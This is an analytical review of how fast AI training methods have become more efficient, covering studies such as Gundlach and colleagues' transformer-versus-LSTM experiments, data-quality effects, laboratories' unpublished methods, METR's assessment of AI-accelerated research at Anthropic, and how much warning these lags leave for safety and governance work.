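The ranges are wide because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. An estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the computation. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

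A second problem is that Anson Ho and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. But some had better methods, and if the same laboratories also had more computation, the statistics can't reliably separate the two advantages. The estimated rate could therefore be too high or too low, but Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

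Simpler evidence suggests that the gain is at least substantial. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a two- to fivefold yearly gain from that comparison. "Several-fold a year" is therefore a reasonable summary, but any more precise number depends on the method.

### Catching up and moving ahead

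Efficiency gains can mean two things. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the computation needed to match an existing level of capability. *Frontier progress* is the improvement in the most capable models that better methods bring for a given amount of computation. A government needs the catch-up rate to predict when small groups will be able to afford a capability, while a forecast of the best models depends on the frontier rate.

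Catch-up progress is probably faster than frontier progress. Followers know the target is reachable, and they can use existing models to produce training data, including by distillation. Catch-up progress is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress requires knowing how well an old method would have worked with today's computation, and hardly anyone trains an outdated method at that scale.

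The most direct estimate of catch-up progress groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on Artificial Analysis's index and tracks the least training computation that had been used to reach each score. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level, and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average. At the lower rate, a capability that first took $100 million of training computation would take about $6 million a year later.

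Critics of this estimate note that the results vary widely. The computation needed fell about twofold a year for one score level and about 30,000-fold for another. The first model to reach a level may also have been unusually inefficient, which makes later progress look faster. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are the most likely examples, but leaving both out only reduces the average from 57 to 44, and the median stays at 16.

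Other objections are harder to answer. Developers of newer models may have tuned them to the benchmarks in the index. Reasoning models also do more of their computation after training, so some of the apparent saving is computation shifted to each use of the model. The evidence for catch-up progress of more than threefold a year is fairly good, but it doesn't support a specific figure of 16-fold or 60-fold.

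### Taking a modern model apart

These estimates are hard to reconcile with how little language models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and both are transformers. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would have to be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Epoch AI found it hard to see where a gain that large could have come from.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model then needed. They measured performance by *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

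| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a training algorithm that adapts the size of each update, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way to encode the order of words (rotary instead of sinusoidal) | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which transforms signals inside the network (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
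| Different schedules for changing the size of updates during training | less than 1.05 |

The gains were even smaller in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting four components at once. Based on the separate tests, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Testing components one by one can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed.

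Next they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network it replaced. At this small scale the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better tokenisers, which split text into pieces for the model, raises the total efficiency gain to about 76 times. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 times, which is almost 300 times as large.

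### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the missing gains appear only in larger models. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on the same web text, and tuned the size of the updates separately for each design. In each case the loss followed a power law,

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training computation, $A$ is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly loss falls as computation grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's lead widened with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient when it used about 10¹⁵ operations and 29 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶. At the scale typical of 2017, the fitted curves put the gain at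 about 77.

This makes the transformer a *scale-dependent innovation*, a method whose compute-efficiency gain grows with training computation. The smaller changes since 2017 mostly don't have this property. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat those changes as equally useful at every scale, although even this small difference in exponents would roughly double their value between 10¹⁶ operations and the scale typical of 2023.

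The other scale-dependent innovation Gundlach and colleagues identified is how to divide computation between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra computation into a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that the data should grow about as fast as the model, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's published formula, rather than training new models, to calculate how much computation this change saves. Their equation gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ operations, a 3.7-fold saving at 1.3 × 10²² and about a sevenfold saving at 10²³.

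The 2020 recommendation was wrong partly because it rested on small models, for which both rules work about equally well. The better rule was hard to find until researchers could run larger experiments. An insight that depends on scale can go unrecognised until such experiments are possible, and some methods that perform worse than their rivals in small tests might perform better in large ones.

By extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues got this breakdown:

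| Source | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two insights, from 2017 and 2022, account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. This suggests that progress in methods comes more from a few large steps than from a steady supply of new ideas, even though the measured gain rises smoothly from year to year. It also suggests that small developers gained much less. At 10¹⁶ operations, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law implies for hardware over ten years.

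### One old insight, year after year

The efficiency gain from a scale-dependent innovation keeps rising for as long as developers keep using more computation. Its growth is easy to calculate from the first version of the experiment, in which, as Epoch AI reports, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the gain follows

$$\text{gain} = a\,C^{b}$$

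then multiplying the computation by 30 multiplied the gain by 26/6.3, and

$$b = \frac{\ln(26/6.3)}{\ln 30} \approx 0.42.$$

The exponents in the revised version give a similar result, 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39.

The training computation of leading models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year. Each year of such growth multiplies the transformer's efficiency gain by between 4^0.39 ≈ 1.7 and 5^0.42 ≈ 2.0. The transformer therefore nearly doubles measured efficiency again each year without any new ideas. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Anson Ho and colleagues found.

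This doubling is measured against the LSTM. Transformers don't get cheaper to train each year for a company that already uses them, but their advantage over LSTMs trained with the same computation grows. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. The measured speed of progress therefore depends on the baseline, much as the lag depends on the start date.

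If much of the past gain came from growing budgets, a forecaster who credits it all to research will overestimate how much progress AI systems would make by taking over research alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training computation. In that case, even a sudden leap in the quality of algorithms has a limited effect until developers have accumulated the computation to use them.

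Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with the direction of this argument but expects the effect to be small. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, against their own recent methods. Their compute grows little in that time, so scale-dependence adds little to the measured gain. The objection is sensible, but we can't tell whether it is right unless companies publish their measurements.

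### How far the curve can be extended

The two-point fit gives a very large gain for big models. From 10¹⁵ to 10²³ operations, computation grows by a factor of 10⁸, so the predicted gain is

$$6.3 \times (10^{8})^{0.42} \approx 14{,}000.$$

With an exponent of 0.39, the same calculation gives about 8,300. The 0.03 difference in the exponent is far too small to notice in the original experiments, but it reduces the gain by about 40%.

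Epoch AI reports that the first version of the study reached a total of more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations, which seemed to explain almost all of the 22,000 from historical data. The revised total, at a somewhat smaller scale, is 3,360, so the historical figure is about 6.5 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the revised total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain throughout, so that conclusion is less sensitive to the exponents than the total is.

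The experiments were also tiny. The final runs took three days on eight chips, and the largest models used tens of thousands of times less computation than the 2023 models the curves are extended to. Even the 29-fold gain involves some extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ operations to match that transformer, and the largest LSTM in the study probably used about 10¹⁷.

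The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. With equally careful tuning, an LSTM might scale better than it did here. Droppo and Elibol's 2021 study of speech also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, but several other earlier studies found that changing the architecture or training algorithm barely affects the scaling exponent.

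Training both the LSTM and the transformer with, say, 10²⁰ operations, still about 3,000 times less than OpenAI used for GPT-3, would help test the main result. If the LSTM continued to follow its scaling curve, the transformer would be several hundred times as efficient. If the transformer were only 50 times as efficient, the main result would be wrong.

### Better data

Better training data could explain some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to scale, as well as some they could not explain. Epoch AI thinks data may account for most of the improvement usually called algorithmic. In 2019 developers trained language models on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter text heavily, carefully choose the mixture and add examples generated by other models. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They considered a published estimate of up to a threefold gain from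 better data too uncertain to include in their total.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, it took a representative open model recipe and a representative public dataset, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different data, it scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data produced a 12-fold efficiency gain over the six years, and better model recipes produced a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from the new data without adopting the new recipe.

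Together these gains come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is below most of the estimates from past models. Patel and Han's result is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' because Patel and Han's comparison leaves out both of the large scale-dependent innovations. It starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and stops at 10¹⁹ operations, where the better division between model size and data saves almost nothing. The remaining improvements are the small kind that also added little in Gundlach and colleagues' study. A 12-fold gain from data would more than fill the 6.5-fold gap in the revised total, although the two studies measured performance differently.

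Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same pages many times, which works less well than using more varied data of lower average quality. If they are right, the gain from better data shrinks with scale while the gain from the transformer grows. They also point out that many improvements to models helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, for instance by preventing failures during training, and an efficiency comparison at a small fixed scale doesn't capture that.

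The lag depends on which explanation is right, because even developers with small budgets can benefit immediately from a better public dataset, while only those who can pay for large training runs get the full benefit of a scale-dependent method. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its review without much growth in training computation, and considers better data the more likely reason. Scale-dependence therefore explains the years up to 2023 better than the most recent ones.

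### What Anthropic disclosed

Evidence from inside a leading company also suggests that recent progress has depended less on larger training runs. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 scaling rule Chinchilla corrected and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss of the company's models over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, much less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan's figures also indicate that algorithmic progress has outpaced the growth in computation.

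backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, adds that the limit of 10²⁶ includes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, and that many of the models used considerably less. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, which might include the largest models, Mythos and Fable. And 10²⁶ operations is still more than 300 times what GPT-3 used, so these models benefit from scale-dependent innovations even if they are smaller than people thought.

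The disclosure also affects estimates of yearly gains, which often rely on outsiders' guesses about computation. If those guesses were too high for recent models but about right for older ones, efficiency has improved more than estimated. If they were too high by the same factor for all models, the yearly rate hardly changes.

Kaplan's post also shows that experiments based on loss can miss large capability gains. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses after *pretraining*, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored 137, below o1 and o3. The gains from training models to reason therefore barely appear in pretraining loss. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some mathematics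 and science benchmarks by as much as they would have with roughly ten times the training computation. No one has published an experiment like the LSTM comparison that shows how this gain changes from small models to the largest ones.

### Waiting for computation

OpenAI may have provided a recent example of methods that had to wait for a larger training run. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the company's loss figures for 13 models trained since GPT-3.5. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research continued, and then applied the accumulated improvements in a few larger runs. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and other factors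 could have contributed, such as more or better code in the training data, since the company measured loss on its own code.

If gw is right, the advance that looked sudden to outsiders in 2026 came partly from research done in 2024 and 2025. A forecaster who assumed the insights were as recent as the advance would have dated them up to two years too late.

The fitted curve for the transformer, with $b = 0.39$, gives a rough estimate of the wait. A tenfold increase in the transformer's advantage over the LSTM requires about 370 times as much training computation, which takes almost four years if computation grows 4.5-fold a year, but eight and a half years if it only doubles each year. Rivals can start using a method once it is published, as the transformer was in 2017, but when they get the full benefit depends on how quickly they can pay for larger training runs.

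## Unpublished methods and unreleased models

When a laboratory keeps an insight to itself, every public record dates it too late. Citation studies count from the paper's publication, code archives from the first upload, and benchmark tables from the model's release, and the laboratory chooses all three dates. The *internal lead* is the time by which a laboratory's unreleased models or unpublished methods are ahead of what outsiders can see.

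A lab's internal lead on a method can differ from its lead on the model built with it. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing how it had trained the model. The release ended OpenAI's internal lead in models, as far as outsiders could tell, but its lead in methods lasted until others worked out an equivalent.

### Delays with known dates

Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Cottier counted from the date each paper would have been ready if written as soon as possible. Both companies seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier thinks these delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but makes no precise estimate of the effect.

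These delays change the measured lag between the two models. DeepMind had Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 and 11 months after OpenAI could have published it. The lag between publications was 19 months, because DeepMind's paper on Gopher did not come out until December 2021.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. The company spent much of that time testing the model and making it safer, so a long delay does not always indicate secrecy. The public had already been using a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing chatbot for five weeks, since February, but Microsoft confirmed this only on the day of the release.

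Companies release some models to selected users first and keep others internal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of making it generally available. Anthropic is also rumoured to have had reasoning models within two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, it waited about five months to release one.

A company can also get more out of a released model than outsiders can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies run their models with vastly more computation than outsiders can. A company would therefore keep part of its advantage even if it released every model immediately.

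### Cottier's forecast about openness

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed about their results than in the previous three years, and they did. OpenAI had published GPT-3's design and training settings, but its GPT-4 report withheld the model's size, training computation, data and method. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic.

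One correct forecast is weak evidence of foresight, especially since companies already had strong commercial reasons for secrecy. Cottier also expected other groups to respond to that secrecy by releasing models openly for at least another five years. Four years later, groups are still releasing open models, although Chinese companies have largely taken over from Meta and the volunteers at EleutherAI. The public record therefore covers followers fairly well, but it is poor for the companies where new capabilities usually appear first.

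Withholding technical details may not delay a rich competitor much. Cottier estimated that publishing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves a follower about 8% of the computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. Concealing that a method works probably delays competitors more, since publicity sped up the development of models like GPT-3 more than any other factor.

### How secrecy shortens the measured lag

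Suppose a laboratory finds a new method in month 0, starts using a model built on it internally in month 3, and releases the model in month 9. A rival copies the model in month 13. Outsiders can count only from the release, so they measure a lag of four months, although the method took 13 months to reach a second group. Before the release, the laboratory had the method for nine months and the model for six.

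Now suppose laboratories used to be more open and would have released the model in month 3. If a rival still took until month 13, outsiders would have measured a lag of ten months. Delaying the release to month 9 would cut the measured lag to four months, although the insight spreads no faster.

This assumes that the rival doesn't depend on the release at all. More generally, let each month of delay in the release delay the copy by $\phi$ months, where $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. After a six-month delay,

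$$\text{measured lag} = 10 - 6(1 - \phi), \qquad \text{true time to spread} = 13 + 6\phi.$$

| Release | Effect on the rival | Copy | Measured lag | True time to spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | – | Month 13 | 10 months | 13 months |
| Month 9 | None ($\phi = 0$) | Month 13 | 4 months | 13 months |
| Month 9 | Half the delay ($\phi = 0.5$) | Month 16 | 7 months | 16 months |
| Month 9 | The whole delay ($\phi = 1$) | Month 19 | 10 months | 19 months |

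With $\phi = 0.5$, a researcher would measure a 30% drop in the lag, even though the insight actually took 23% longer to spread. Secrecy shortens the measured lag whenever rivals can make some progress before the release.

DeepSeek had already developed its training algorithm when OpenAI released o1. The date from which to measure the delay is also uncertain. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems, and later reports linked it to o1. DeepSeek's R1 came 14 months after the Reuters report, compared with four months after o1's release. Outsiders don't know how much of o1's method existed at the time of the report, so the longer figure is only a rough guide.

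These dates also weaken the case that the fastest followers have sped up. By public dates, Gopher followed GPT-3 by seven months and R1 followed o1 by four. The lags become 11 and 14 months if they are counted from when OpenAI could have published GPT-3 and from the first report of Q*. These start dates aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-3 paper was nearly finished and Q* was an early project. But the three-month difference between the public lags is too small to establish a trend when the internal leads could be longer than that.

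### METR's look inside Anthropic

Outsiders rarely see unreleased models' scores, but METR did in 2026, when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied internal models' benchmark scores, measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, and its own forecasts.

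*METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that METR had to request data from Anthropic item by item and that Anthropic refused a few requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

METR defined acceleration as the ratio of two growth rates. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards, which gives

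$$\frac{29}{15} \approx 1.9.$$

When a quantity grows exponentially, its rates of progress are compared using the logarithms of its yearly growth factors. Park repeats an invented example from METR in which a quantity used to double every year and now grows ninefold, but would grow only threefold without help from AI. Progress is then ln 9 / ln 2 ≈ 3.2 times as fast as before, and ln 9 / ln 3 = 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR could observe the old and current rates at Anthropic but had to guess the rate without AI, so its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration depends on that guess.

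METR included unreleased models by dating each one from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz reports that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Such a calculation must date every model the same way. Suppose a company improves steadily by 15 points a year and always releases a model three months after its staff get it. If someone dates an older model by its release and a model 15 points better by internal access, a year of progress will appear to have taken nine months, and the apparent rate will be 20 points a year, a third too high.

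The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Varying the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

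Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. For well-specified tasks, most of the team settled on roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. That range summarizes the evidence better than the confidence interval does.

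Readers can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

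Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. The company also has an interest in keeping embarrassing details private, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the redactions. If the stated reason is accurate, Anthropic had methods or findings that its competitors lacked.

In a public document in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

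A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

### When AI does the research

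To turn an idea into a capability gain, researchers have to write the code, test the idea in small experiments and then use it in a full training run. AI helps most obviously with the code. According to one Anthropic researcher cited by Brinsa, staff were once put off some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and they now test far more ideas. An experiment that is ready in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips, so the total time falls by less than the coding time does.

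Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on both methods and training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and computation for experiments matter equally, which means that

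$$\text{speed of finding new methods} \propto L^{0.5} K^{0.5},$$

where $L$ is the amount of research work and $K$ is the computation available for experiments. If $K$ stays the same, $L$ has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls in October, when they reported working about 12 times as fast with the best internal model. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

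Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the equal weights. Douglas and Verstyuk, in their study of long-run AI progress, gave labour an exponent of 0.8. With that value, a two- to threefold speed-up in finding methods needs only

$$2^{1/0.8} \approx 2.4 \quad \text{to} \quad 3^{1/0.8} \approx 3.9$$

times as much research work, before allowing for harder ideas. Douglas and Verstyuk took their exponent from American research companies in general, and AI laboratories probably depend more on computation than these do. Still, a doubling of progress doesn't prove that researchers have become ten times as productive.

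According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working entirely on its own could not yet produce major advances in the core work of training models, but researchers saw early signs that this might soon change. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

Outsiders could miss even a large acceleration for a while, because a company can use a model to build the next one before releasing either. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new generation every six months and releases each one six months later. It is always one generation ahead of what the public can use. If AI cuts the time per generation to three months and the release delay stays the same, the laboratory will be two generations ahead. Its lead is still six months, but at Anthropic's two rates of progress, that lead grows from 7.5 points to 14.5.

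Outsiders would notice only after the six-month wait that new models were arriving more often, or that each was a larger improvement on the last.

### What limits secrecy

Rivals may discover an unpublished method themselves. Cottier guessed that this would have taken about six months for GPT-3. Many more people now work on models like GPT-3, which should make rediscovery faster. But a laboratory whose AI systems do much of its research might find new methods faster than its rivals rediscover the old ones.

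Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. It seemed to Cottier that leaks had played no part by 2022, but they have since given rivals useful information. One indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus series, and reports about Q* came out ten months before o1. Neither leak revealed the method, but competitors could learn from both which direction a leading company thought worth pursuing.

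Companies also have financial reasons to release their models. An unreleased model earns nothing from customers, and a competitor's release can make it look outdated before it goes on sale. Selling shares also requires companies to disclose some information. Cotra reports that Anthropic, in its filing for a stock market listing, warned investors that it might be about to reach its threshold for dramatically faster progress.

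Commercial pressure to release models could weaken if they become valuable enough for research. Chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, so a company might earn more in the long run by keeping its best model for its own staff. There is no systematic record of the wait between internal use and release, so it isn't clear whether it has grown or shrunk since GPT-4's seven months.

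Leaks, job changes and rediscovery make secrecy less effective, but they also make the public record more misleading, because they give rivals an unrecorded head start. When laboratories release a model, they could correct much of the error by stating the day most of their staff first had access to it. Researchers could use that date to measure how long capabilities take to spread, and laboratories could publish it without revealing anything about how the model works.

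## How much warning the lags leave for safety work and governance

How much warning time a capability leaves depends on when a safeguard against it must work. If the danger is that anyone could download the capability, the deadline is the release of the first open-weight model that has it. Suppose this model comes $L$ months after the first closed one, testers need $d$ months to recognise the capability in the closed model, and a response takes $R$ months. The warning time is $L - d$, and the margin left over is

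$$M = (L - d) - R.$$

In the autumn of 2026, open-weight models were about six to seven months behind in cyber skills. If the lag is 6.5 months and evaluation takes one month, 5.5 months of warning remain. A safeguard that takes three months to build would be ready 2.5 months early. A law whose measures start 18 months after it passes would be 12.5 months late, even if legislators passed it on the day the testers raised the alarm. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would take effect 18 months after it passes.

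In July 2026, the UK's AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months. With a lag of four months, a three-month safeguard would be ready only on the day of the open release, and any delay in testing would make it late. The law would be late even with a lag of seven months.

A negative margin shows how early the work has to begin. Legislators would have to pass such a law about a year before anyone detected the capability, so they couldn't tailor it to a specific danger. They could still require tests and safeguards for any dangerous capabilities found in later models.

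### Three kinds of warning

This calculation covers the warning that a frontier capability is about to become widely available. Safety teams and governments also need to know about an insight before it leads to a wave of capability gains, and about a hazard before it does harm. Each kind of warning depends on different evidence.

An insight can be public for years before the capability gains that follow from it. For example, Google researchers reported the success of step-by-step prompting two years and eight months before the first reasoning model came out. Most of the evidence on such delays comes from histories of famous advances and from citation records, which mainly identify important insights in hindsight. Training experiments could give earlier notice, because a series of small tests may show that a method's benefit grows with computation. But researchers would have to test many methods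 that turn out to be unimportant, and the results still wouldn't show which dangerous skills a promising method will produce.

The best evidence on how soon a frontier capability will spread comes from benchmark gaps and case studies of replication. The lags they show are only months long, but researchers can measure them repeatedly and check old estimates against later releases.

Incident reports and security agencies provide evidence on how long a hazard takes to cause harm. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported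 that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. But in November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The June warning therefore came about three months before the rise, and public confirmation came up to 12 weeks after the rise began. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, so organisations that spent the summer fixing these would have been better protected. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This leaves more time to prepare, but nobody can yet check whether the forecast is right.

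### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can reach more people while its first developer keeps its lead. Their model turns spending on training into performance in two steps:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent, $f_h$ gives the number of operations it buys, and $f_a$ gives the performance $p$ that those operations produce. Chips become cheaper and methods improve, so both functions rise over time. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the *performance effect*. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had earlier described both effects for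 methods that need less training data.

The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. That is a 200-fold fall in four years, or about 3.8-fold a year. If costs fall by a factor of $g$ each year and a follower's budget is $m$ times smaller than the leader's, the follower can afford the leader's present capability after

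$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

years. At the ImageNet rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 21 months, and one with a hundredth would need three and a half years. The leader benefits from the same falling costs, so it would still be ahead when the follower got there.

Actual follower lags are much shorter because few people have to train their own models. Well-funded companies release theirs openly, and followers can also learn from closed models. Open releases therefore usually determine the warning time. Banning them could help only for a limited time, because the access effect means that many groups would eventually be able to train an equivalent model themselves.

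Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous capability reaches malicious or irresponsible users the *critical period*. They hope that leading developers will use it to protect others, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well if performance approaches a ceiling, because followers then catch up. It may also fail in biology, where even a stronger model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

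Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. A government can keep track of the frontier because training the best models takes enormous computing clusters. But reaching a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to keep it from terrorists indefinitely would have to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land came under scrutiny.

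Toner would use the buffer to prepare society instead. She suggests helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, building new defensive software with the best available models, and stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics. She offers these ideas only as a sketch because they lie outside her expertise.

If people can clearly forecast a capability, the buffer can start before any model has it. When OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun. In the calculation above, a forecast two months before the closed model's release sets $d$ to −2, which lengthens the warning time from 5.5 months to 8.5.

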